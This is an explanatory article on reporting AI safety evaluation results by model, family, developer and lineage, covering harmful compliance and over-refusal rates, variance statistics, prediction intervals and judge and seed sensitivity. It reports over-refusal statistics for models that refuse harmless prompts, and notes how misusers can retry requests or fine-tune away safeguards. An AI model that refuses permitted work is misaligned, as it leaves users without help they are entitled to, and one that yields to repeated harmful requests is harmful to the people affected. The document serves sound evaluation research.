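# Reporting AI safety evaluation results by model, family, developer or lineage

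## What do model, family, developer and lineage mean?

Safety evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test how a model responds to dangerous or delicate requests. An evaluator runs the test on one version of one model, but researchers, journalists and officials often report the result as a fact about a model family such as Llama, a company such as DeepSeek, or everything built on the same underlying model. Whether that is justified depends on which models are in the group and what the claim about the group is supposed to mean.

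### What a safety evaluation measures

In the simplest design, an evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts to a model, labels every response and reports a share. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, did this for 21 models that anyone can download. They used four public prompt sets and collected over 7.1 million pairs of prompt and response. Two of the 21 models also acted as judges and labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Two rates follow from the labels:

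- The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives unsafe help, $P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, $P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless prompt})$.

One rate is a share of harmless prompts and the other a share of harmful prompts, so neither can substitute for the other. Across the 21 models, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On OR-Bench, a prompt set built around harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe help on 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts but still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, so a reader who saw only its refusal rate would have thought it very cautious.

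Every such figure holds under stated conditions. Al Hasan and Biswas set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the output, to zero for all models so that others could reproduce the run. In the model card for its R1 series, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, including for benchmarking, and warns of endless repetition or incoherent output outside that range. Both choices are defensible, but they may give different rates. The choice of judge also matters. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges gave very similar over-refusal rates but substantially different harmful compliance rates.

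Both rates describe propensity, which is what a model tends to do, rather than capability, which is what it can do when pushed. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability roughly as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, tests the two separately. Its capability tests include expert questions in virology, on which the model scored about as well as human experts. Its one propensity test checks for dishonesty, meaning answers that contradict what the model has demonstrably learned.

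A strong capability does not imply a good or bad propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. More capability generally means more success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore model success as likely when a propensity falls inside an "ideal band" and less likely on either side of it. Caution fits this pattern reasonably well, since too little leads to harmful compliance and too much leads to over-refusal, although the near-zero correlation above suggests that a single scale is too simple.

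A grouped claim such as "X's models are dangerous" can mean that the models often help with harmful requests or that their help would be useful to a criminal. A harmful compliance rate measures only the first. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), notes that better reasoning makes a harmful plan more workable once someone has got past the model's refusals.

### From version to lineage

A **model version** is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, together with its settings and safeguards. It is the only unit that anyone tests directly. In one paper, for example, DeepSeek's researchers compared their own model with the 13 May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the 20 November 2024 version as a judge.

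Safeguards belong in the definition because they can change a score substantially on their own. DeepSeek's official service checks each user query against a list of keywords, passes flagged conversations to a second model for review, and can then retract the answer. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives the model a safety score of 89.3 out of 100 with this system and 35.0 without it, on the same weights. DeepSeek attributes the low score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. With the model's written-out reasoning hidden, the score without the safeguards was 58.0. A report that identified the system only as "R1" could accurately give any of these scores.

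A **model** is what a developer releases under one name, which may cover several versions. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and the *DeepSeek R1* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalogue of open models, now links to DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the latest version. So a claim about "DeepSeek-R1" is already a claim about a small group of versions.

A **model family** is a set of models that a developer releases under a shared name, usually in several sizes or generations. Meta's Llama is the standard example. Al Hasan and Biswas followed it from Llama-2-7B through Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, where 7B and 8B mean seven and eight billion weights. Researchers use the term loosely. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes families as "different developers or systems". Al Hasan and Biswas prefer "ecosystem",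 which they apply to Llama (a family), DeepSeek (a company) and whole regions. Two papers that report a "family effect" may therefore have compared different things.

The **developer**, also called the "lab" or "provider", is the company or laboratory that trains and releases a model. DeepSeek, for example, is the developer of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Trackers commonly sort models by developer. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B* page attributes the model to DeepSeek, although its name also includes Qwen, another company's model family.

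**Lineage** is the line of descent of a model through the models that went into making it. Three terms are enough to follow it:

- The base model is the result of the first large training run, before anyone trains it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3-Base came out of a run on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text.
- Post-training is everything after that run. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The last reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 included a reward for harmlessness.
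- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 share lineage in two ways. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and some of R1's post-training data comes from V3's. Lineage can also arise unintentionally. DeepSeek trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, but its researchers observed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. A model's documented lineage may therefore omit some of its ancestors.

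### One model in three places

Models, families, developers and lineages do not always nest. One exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek released alongside DeepSeek-R1. If the units did nest, each model would belong to one family, each family to one developer, and each lineage would stay inside one company. An analyst could then get the result for a larger unit by averaging the results for the smaller units within it.

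DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is listed under the account "deepseek-ai" with the tag "qwen2". According to its model card, DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, part of the Qwen series of the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on samples generated by DeepSeek-R1. It can therefore be grouped by developer with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, by base with Alibaba's Qwen models, or by teacher with the other models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Some of those models were neither built on an Alibaba model nor developed by DeepSeek.

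| Model | Developer | Starting model | Maker of the starting model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | DeepSeek-R1 |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Hugging Face | a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba | DeepSeek-R1 |

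The last row comes from Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* page. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, set out to replicate DeepSeek's 7B student. It trained nearly the same base model on 350,000 checked reasoning samples from the same teacher, so the two models have almost the same ancestry but different developers.

The first three rows share a developer, a teacher and a name, so *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) refers to a "DeepSeek-R1-Distill" family. But the family is built on models from two other companies, and those models were at different stages of training. Meta had already post-trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct before DeepSeek used it, while Llama-3.1-8B was a base model with no post-training.

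Calling DeepSeek-R1 the "teacher" is fair shorthand, but the finished model that people tested under that name did not produce most of the training samples. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper divides the roughly 800,000 samples into about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. The reasoning samples came from an intermediate checkpoint, a version of the model saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning and before the harmlessness reward was introduced. Much of the rest reused training data from DeepSeek-V3.

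Secondary sources can also contradict the developer's account of a model's lineage. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) classifies DeepSeek's 7B student model as a Qwen derivative but gives its base as the general Qwen2.5-7B, whereas DeepSeek names the mathematics variant. *ChatAD* (2026) attributes the student to DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek describes only fine-tuning on samples. Anyone who groups models by lineage should rely on the developer's own documents.

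How results are grouped determines whose record a result counts towards. Al Hasan and Biswas contrast "DeepSeek-R1-7B" with Qwen-2.5-7B as representatives of different ecosystems. The only 7B model in DeepSeek's R1 release is a distilled model built on Qwen, so this is almost certainly the one they tested. Their grouping counts its high harmful compliance rate against DeepSeek, but if they had grouped by base model, the same rate would have counted against Qwen.

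A model can have more than one parent, so lineage is not a tree. The Hugging Face page *Qwen2.5-Math-DeepSeekR1-Sens-7B* describes a model made by merging the weights of DeepSeek's 7B student with those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student's own base. The merged model therefore has two parents, one of which is also its grandparent. Statisticians call units that overlap in this way crossed rather than nested. Luettgau and colleagues rightly describe the questions in an evaluation as nested, with repeated attempts inside questions, questions inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. The models being evaluated form such a hierarchy only if the analyst picks one grouping and drops the others.

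### Summary, prediction or judgement

Someone who writes "Developer X's models are unsafe" may be summarising results for the models tested, predicting how untested models will behave, or judging X itself, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Read as a summary, the sentence covers only the tested models. The evidence for it is a list of the versions tested, with the settings, safeguards and prompts used, the rate for each version, and the threshold above which a rate counts as unsafe. If X has released six models and a tester has run all six, the list is complete, and a seventh model's behaviour cannot refute the summary. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts and from labelling mistakes. Luettgau and colleagues observe that most evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty, so even this modest reading is often less well supported than it should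 be.

A hospital deciding whether to adopt X's next model needs a prediction, and testing more prompts on the models already evaluated will not help much. A million responses from one model give a very precise estimate of that model's rate, but they still count as only one observation of X. To make the prediction, the hospital needs results from several of X's models, some idea of how much they differ, and a reason to think the next one will come out of a similar process. For the generations they tested, Al Hasan and Biswas consider a single snapshot reasonably representative of its post-training lineage. Whether that holds for future generations depends on whether developers keep their post-training objectives stable, which they say their data cannot establish.

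To judge X is to say that it did something wrong, or failed to do something it owed to others. Test rates are relevant but not enough, because the judgement also depends on what X controlled, what it knew and what it could reasonably have done. Suppose that a website runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the copy explains how to make a weapon. Alibaba trained the base model. DeepSeek chose that model, fine-tuned it on samples it had selected and released the result under its own name. The website's operator decided which safeguards to add, and may have fine-tuned the weights again. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper warns that further fine-tuning can compromise a public model's built-in protections, and recommends that others who deploy DeepSeek-R1 add a risk control system like DeepSeek's own. A harmful compliance rate cannot settle whether that warning and recommendation were enough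 to fulfil DeepSeek's duty.

A judgement can also need much less testing than a prediction. If X released one model without any safety checks, that may be enough to blame X, however well its other five models behave. But to claim that X does worse than its competitors, the comparison has to be fair to X. DeepSeek's HarmBench table lists 35.0 for DeepSeek-R1 without safeguards and 72.7 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure includes whatever external safeguards OpenAI had in place, so comparing the two scores directly would be unfair to DeepSeek.

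## What can an average over a group hide?

A claim about a developer or a family usually rests on an average over the models that someone tested. Suppose that two invented developers, A and B, have each released four models, and that an evaluator has measured these harmful compliance rates:

| Invented developer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
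| A | 1% | 2% | 2% | 35% | 10% | 16.7 points |
| B | 9% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 0.8 points |

The means are equal, but none of A's models has a rate near 10%. Three are much safer than any of B's models, and the fourth gives unsafe help more than three times as often as B's worst model. The standard deviation is roughly a model's typical distance from its developer's mean. Printing it beside the mean would be enough to warn readers that A's models differ widely.

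The word "average" is ambiguous too. Suppose the evaluator sends 7,000 prompts to A's fourth model and 1,000 to each of the others. Pooling all 10,000 responses gives 25%, because most came from the worst model. Meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines separate studies, often weights each result by its precision. Rates near zero have small sampling errors, so with equal numbers of prompts this method would give A's three safe models about 98% of the weight and put A's average at 2.2%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which tested 34 models on 200 questions each, rules out these other readings in one sentence by specifying that its averages are over models and not pooled over responses.

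### Variation within and between developers

The variance of a set of rates is the average squared distance from their mean. If every developer has the same number of models, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{GK}\sum_{g,m}(r_{gm}-\bar r)^2}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{GK}\sum_{g,m}(r_{gm}-\bar r_g)^2}_{\text{within developers}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}(\bar r_g-\bar r)^2}_{\text{between developers}}$$

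Here $r_{gm}$ is the rate of model $m$ from developer $g$, $\bar r_g$ is that developer's mean, $\bar r$ is the overall mean, and each of the $G$ developers has $K$ models.

The variance is 208.5 among A's models and 0.5 among B's, so the within-developer part is the average of the two, 104.5. (The standard deviations above are slightly larger than these variances imply because they include the usual correction for small samples.) The between-developer part is zero because both developers average 10%. Knowing who made a model would not change the best guess of its rate, but it would change how far off that guess is likely to be.

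A third invented developer, C, has rates of 29, 30, 30 and 31%. The variance between B and C is 100 and the variance within them is 0.5, so 99.5% of the variation lies between developers, and the developer's name is almost enough to predict the rate.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies the same formula to models that label combinations of image and text as safe or unsafe. It groups prompts, not models, into three families of five. Differences within a prompt family made up 87% of the variance in scores, and differences between the family averages made up the other 13%.

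The **intraclass correlation** expresses the split as a single number:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The two variances now describe the wider population of developers and models, as estimated from the ones tested. For A and B the standard estimate is −0.33, which analysts conventionally report as zero. For B and C the result is 0.997. A value near one means that two models from the same developer are much more alike than two models from different developers. Testing a fifth model then adds little evidence about the developer, and the number of models overstates the effective sample size.

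Evaluators already use this statistic for other kinds of groups. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two AI judges score the same answers 50 times and found correlations of about 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so measurement error made up about 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which uses language models to rate texts, includes a separate component for the provider. It uses raw scores because putting every provider on a common scale would erase the differences in level between them. Claims about a developer's safety also concern those differences.

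The intraclass correlation has two weaknesses as a summary of safety results. It depends on which developers are compared. With the same results for B's models, it is zero when they are compared with A's and almost one when they are compared with C's. It also uses one within-developer variance for all developers. For A and B, this gives a standard deviation of 11.8 points, which is too low for A and far too high for B.

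### How different could the next model be?

Observed rates differ partly because the models differ and partly because each model answered a limited number of prompts. Meta-analysts separate the two with a random-effects model, which Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, set out for medical studies. With AI models in place of studies, it is:

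$$r_i\sim N(\theta_i,\,s_i^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\mu,\,\tau^2)$$

Each model has a true rate $\theta_i$, which the evaluator observes with sampling error $s_i$. The true rates vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$ (**tau**), measured in percentage points like the rates. A simple estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the observed rates minus the average sampling variance. A model with rate $p$ on $n$ prompts has sampling variance $p(1-p)/n$.

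With 1,000 prompts per model, A's observed variance is 278 and sampling alone would produce about 0.7, so tau stays at about 16.7 points. B's observed variance is 0.67, but sampling alone would produce about 0.90. Four models with identical true rates would typically differ at least as much as B's do, so the estimate of tau for B is zero.

This estimate's accuracy depends on the sampling errors used to calculate it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An analyst who uses these errors subtracts too little noise and mistakes the rest for differences between models.

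**I-squared** is the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain, roughly $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$. It is easy to misread as a measure of how much models differ. More prompts shrink $s^2$ and leave $\tau^2$ alone, so I-squared climbs towards 100% for any group whose members are not exactly identical. Taking the invented rates as the true ones gives:

| Prompts per model | Expected I-squared, A | Expected I-squared, B |
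|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 43% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

An evaluator who tested B's models on 100,000 prompts and A's on 100 would get a higher I-squared for B, even though the true differences between A's models are twenty times as large.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed that I-squared rises with trial size by simulating larger and larger versions of the trials in a meta-analysis of 70 heart-attack trials, while holding the true variation constant. When the trials were 64 times as large, I-squared had risen from 18.6% to 96.0%, while the estimates of $\tau^2$ varied only at random. This problem is especially likely in automated safety tests, because running more prompts costs little. Al Hasan and Biswas collected over 300,000 responses per model,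 and at that size almost any set of models would have an I-squared near 100%. The guide *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* notes that I-squared is usually high when the results are proportions, as harmful compliance rates are. Rücker and colleagues recommend judging by $\tau^2$ instead, but *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% reported tau or its square.

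A hospital that wants to know about a developer's next model needs a **prediction interval**, the range in which the true rate of a new, comparable model should fall. Siemens and colleagues compute the 95% interval as:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{K-1,\,0.975}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+SE(\hat\mu)^2}$$

$K$ is the number of models, and $t$ is a multiplier that grows as $K$ shrinks and equals 3.18 for four models. If there are enough prompts to make sampling error negligible, B's interval runs from 7.1% to 12.9%, while A's runs from −49% to 69%, which includes impossible negative rates.

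The usual remedy is to calculate on the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and convert back. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, did this because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8. B's interval then becomes 7.4% to 13.3%, and A's runs from almost 0% to about 96%, so A's four results are almost no help in predicting the result for its fifth model.

A confidence interval does not show how much results vary around the mean, only how precisely the mean is known. In a medical example from Siemens and colleagues, an exercise programme for heart patients improved quality of life by 7.4 points on average, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.3. But the prediction interval ran from an improvement of about 20 points to a deterioration of 5.

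They also propose reporting the share of comparable cases expected to fall beyond a threshold. If the threshold is a 20% harmful compliance rate, the same log-odds calculation predicts that about one in five of A's future models will exceed it, compared with about one in 500 of B's. A procurement officer would probably find this share easier to use than an interval.

These figures look more exact than they are. Siemens and colleagues consider five studies a minimum, and ten preferable when the studies are varied. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses to see how often the intervals are right. With five studies and large true differences, the most reliable method's intervals covered the intended 95% of true effects on average, but about 60% of them were so wide that they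 covered over 99%, while a few covered only 20 to 60%. Nobody can tell from a single interval which kind it is. More models would help, but few developers have even ten comparable ones.

### When the mix of models reverses the ranking

Differences in which models were tested can even make the safer developer look worse. Here A and B have new invented rates, which depend only on the size of the model:

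| Invented developer | Rate, large models | Rate, small models | Models tested | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 1 large, 4 small | 16.4% |
| B | 4% | 24% | 4 large, 1 small | 8.0% |

Suppose developer A has one large model that fails 2% of safety tests and four small models that each fail 20%, while developer B has four large models that each fail 4% and one small model that fails 24%. A is safer at each size, but its average failure rate is 16.4%, about twice B's 8%, because most of A's models are small and most of B's are large. Weighting the two sizes equally gives 11% for A and 14% for B, and A would have the lower average under any weights that were the same for both developers.

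This is Simpson's paradox, and the standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the stylised figures in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, the university admitted 84% of men and 78% of women. But one faculty admitted 97% of women and 91% of men, and the other admitted 33% of women and 20% of men. A much larger share of the women than of the men had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

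Averages can also hide effects in tests of language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall results showed no such harm, but when the researchers separated the contexts, they found that bias had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The aggregate hid the effect rather than reversing it, but a reader who saw only the overall results would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

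Evaluators should not always split the results as finely as they can. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* treats the paradox as an extreme form of confounding, in which some other difference between the groups distorts the comparison. If the question is whose safety training works better, size is a confounder because the evaluator happened to test different sizes. But suppose the two columns were "with safety training" and "without safety training", and A had skipped the training for four of its five models. Comparing A and B within each column would then hide the effect of A's decision to skip the training, which made its models dangerous. An evaluator should adjust for differences in what was sampled, but not for choices that the claim is meant to hold the developer responsible for.

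### Different uses need different summaries

Return to the first set of rates, where A has three safe models and one at 35%. If that model carries 5% of A's traffic and the other three share the rest equally, the usage-weighted rate is:

$$0.05\times35\%+0.95\times\frac{1\%+2\%+2\%}{3}\approx3.3\%$$

At 80% of the traffic, the result is about 28.3%. B's rate barely moves, whatever its customers choose.

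| Summary | A | B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over models | 10% | 10% | a model picked at random |
| Median | 2% | 10% | a typical model |
| Usage-weighted, 5% on the worst model | 3.3% | 9.7% | harmful requests, if traffic splits this way |
| Usage-weighted, 80% on the worst model | 28.3% | 10.7% | harmful requests, if traffic splits this way |
| Worst model | 35% | 11% | a misuser who can choose the model |

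The usage-weighted rows should weight each model by its share of *harmful* requests, because the harmful compliance rate is a share of those requests only. Developers are more likely to know each model's share of total traffic, which can differ. If users learn that A's weakest model rarely refuses, it might receive 80% of harmful requests but only 5% of all traffic, and the relevant figure would then be 28.3%.

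A misuser who can choose any model will choose the least safe one, so A's three safe models offer no protection. A misuser can also send each request to all four models in a group. This would succeed between 35% and 40% of the time for A and between 11% and 40% for B, depending on how often the models fail on the same prompts. If B's models fail independently of each other, the rate is about 34%, which is close to A's. B's low worst-model rate is therefore reassuring only if its models fail on the same prompts. A table of rates by model can't show whether they do, so the evaluator has to compare the responses prompt by prompt.

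The worst result in a group also tends to overstate that model's true failure rate, because it is partly due to bad luck. If four identical models with a true failure rate of 10% were each tested on 100 prompts, the worst measured rate would be about 13% on average. A developer with twenty such models would look even worse, because it had more chances of an unlucky result. An evaluator should therefore retest the worst model on new prompts before reporting it.

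### When the average is enough

An average does little harm when the differences within the group are too small to affect the decision. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* makes the same point about medicine: similar results across studies give some assurance about the effect in new patients, but the effect is hard to predict when results differ widely, unless the reasons for the difference are well understood.

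"Too little" has to be defined in percentage points, preferably before testing. Rücker and colleagues suggest setting a maximum tolerable tau in advance. The dyspnoea review pooled its results only where the prediction interval was no wider than 10%. Under that rule, B's results could be averaged but A's could not. Whether an average is adequate also depends on the decision it is used for. If a buyer rejects any model with a rate above 20%, B's average of 10% can fairly replace all four results. If the limit is 10%, one of B's models fails and the average hides it.

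Averages for two developers are comparable only if they cover the same mix of model sizes or use a common set of weights, and the weights have to reflect the use in question. Even then, a mean is the wrong summary of the risk from a misuser who can choose which model to use.

### Reading noise as difference

Publishing every model's result avoids these problems, but readers may then rank the models, even those that differ only by chance. B's best model has a rate of 9% and its worst 11%. With 1,000 separate prompts per model, a difference must be at least about 2.6 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this 2-point difference is not significant.

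Using the same prompts for both models helps, because a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found from a very large number of such comparisons that the standard error of a difference is often about the same as that of a single model's score. This rule of thumb comes mainly from capability tests. By it, B's two models would need to differ by about 1.9 points, and they differ by slightly more. But they are the most extreme of six possible pairs, and a standard correction for six comparisons raises the requirement to about 2.5 points.

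Rankings rarely correct for the number of pairs being compared. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas had only overall scores, and comparing the models question by question may have left fewer than three gaps non-significant. Most safety tests use far fewer than 14,000 prompts, which usually makes a gap of the same size harder to distinguish from chance.

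An analysis can also be too cautious. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, sent 250 prompts in ten domains, such as misinformation and privacy, to 20 commercial models. Average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. An overall test found that the models differed ($p=0.04$), but after correction no pairwise difference was significant, even between the highest- and lowest-scoring models. Contreras attributes this to the small sample and expects a larger test to reveal real differences.

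The choice of statistical test probably matters at least as much. The test counted differences between domains as noise, although every model faced the same ten domains and the average score was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The published test statistics imply that domains account for about 64% of the variation among the 200 scores and models for about 15%, leaving 21% unexplained. If only that 21% is treated as noise, the statistic for differences between models rises from 1.68 to about 6.4, and the gap needed for a significant difference between two models falls from roughly 40 points to roughly 21. The 34-point gap between the top and bottom models is then clearly more than noise. The top five models, from Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI, are within one point of each other, so their order is still not meaningful.

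## How stable is the score of a single model?

A single model's score depends on chance, who labels the answers, what else is in the prompt and which safeguards are active. The comparisons so far have left this out and treated each model as having one true rate, which more prompts would estimate more precisely. If these factors can move one model's score by 10 points, a 5-point gap between two developers may not reflect any difference between the developers.

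### Running the same test twice

A language model usually picks each word fragment at random from a list of likely ones, and a number called the seed determines those picks. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. An AI judge labelled all 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

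To measure how far this would mislead an evaluator who asks only once, Larsen treated the most common of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 labels as the truth. A single answer matched that label 92.5% of the time. That figure mixes temperatures, which most tests don't do. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared one answer with the majority of five, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

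These are errors about individual requests, and in an overall rate most of them cancel out. Suppose that 9.7% of answers differ from the majority, as at temperature 1, and that requests flip independently of each other. Over 876 requests, the compliance rate would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most about

$$\sqrt{0.097/876}\approx 0.0105,$$

or 1 percentage point. At temperature 0 the limit is about 0.4 points. With only 50 requests at temperature 1, however, it is 4.4 points, so a small test needs several answers per request.

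Flips matter more to a misuser, who can ask again. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 attempts. Larsen estimates that a misuser would need two attempts on average to get full compliance from the median combination in this group.

At temperature 0, 5 to 12% of requests still got mixed labels, even though the model then always picks the most likely next token, which should remove the randomness. Larsen suspects rounding differences in the graphics chips. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical answers with all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels for nine of the 154 requests on which Qwen's five answers were identical. So the zero temperature that Al Hasan and Biswas chose makes a run easier to reproduce but doesn't guarantee the same result.

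### Rewording the judge's instructions

The choice of judge affects a model's score more than the seed does. Larsen had two judges label about 35,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B, which belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, found full compliance in 5.6% of the answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku found it in 8.3%. The second rate is higher by about half, even though the judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, because most answers were plain refusals and the harmful compliance rate depends on the few that were not.

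Even one judge can give very different rates when its instructions change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one answer from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim check or an overall verdict, and half of each type cast the judge as an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each combination and used the same definition of harm throughout.

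| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Mean over 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 26.2% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% |

The average range was 13.4 points. Most of it came from surface differences in wording. Among three versions with the same structure and the same role for the judge, rates still differed by up to 10.8 points on average. One of the stricter versions described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" and a more lenient one as a "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the experiment can't show which wording is right.

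Most of the variation came from copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 wordings, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they account for roughly 10 of the 12 points by which the six-model average moved. Larsen also found them by far the least stable. Reporting copyright separately would probably remove most of this variation, at least on HarmBench.

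A stricter wording usually raised the rates of several models at once, so comparisons between models under the same wording were more stable than the rates themselves. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 wordings, but its lead varied from 5 to 15 percentage points over GLM-5 and from 10 to 32 over GPT-4.1. Comparisons between models scored under different wordings are much less reliable. An evaluator who used the wording most favourable to DeepSeek V3 would report a rate of 13.3% for that model, and one who used the wording least favourable to GLM-5 would report 26.6% for GLM-5. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that GLM-5 was twice as dangerous as DeepSeek V3.

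### Changing what the model has to work with

In safety tests of finished products, evaluators also choose what material the model receives with the question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* covers 34 models from seven families. Each model answered the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a clinician acted on it.

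| Condition | What the model received besides the question | Mean high-risk error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | nothing | 12.0% |
| Clean evidence | a clinician's short explanation supporting the correct answer | 2.6% |
| Conflict evidence | the same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 3.5% |
| Standard retrieval | text from a single search of Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site | 9.6% |
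| Agentic retrieval | a report compiled by a multi-step search | 10.3% |
| Maximum context | as much retrieved text as the model could take in | 10.6% |

The researchers split the variance in these rates by condition and model family, much as the previous section split it between and within developers. Condition accounted for 45% of the variance and family for 8%. Another 4% came from the interaction of the two, as some families reacted more strongly to a condition than others. For accuracy, condition accounted for 43% and family for 9%. The researchers conclude that safety was a property of the deployment.

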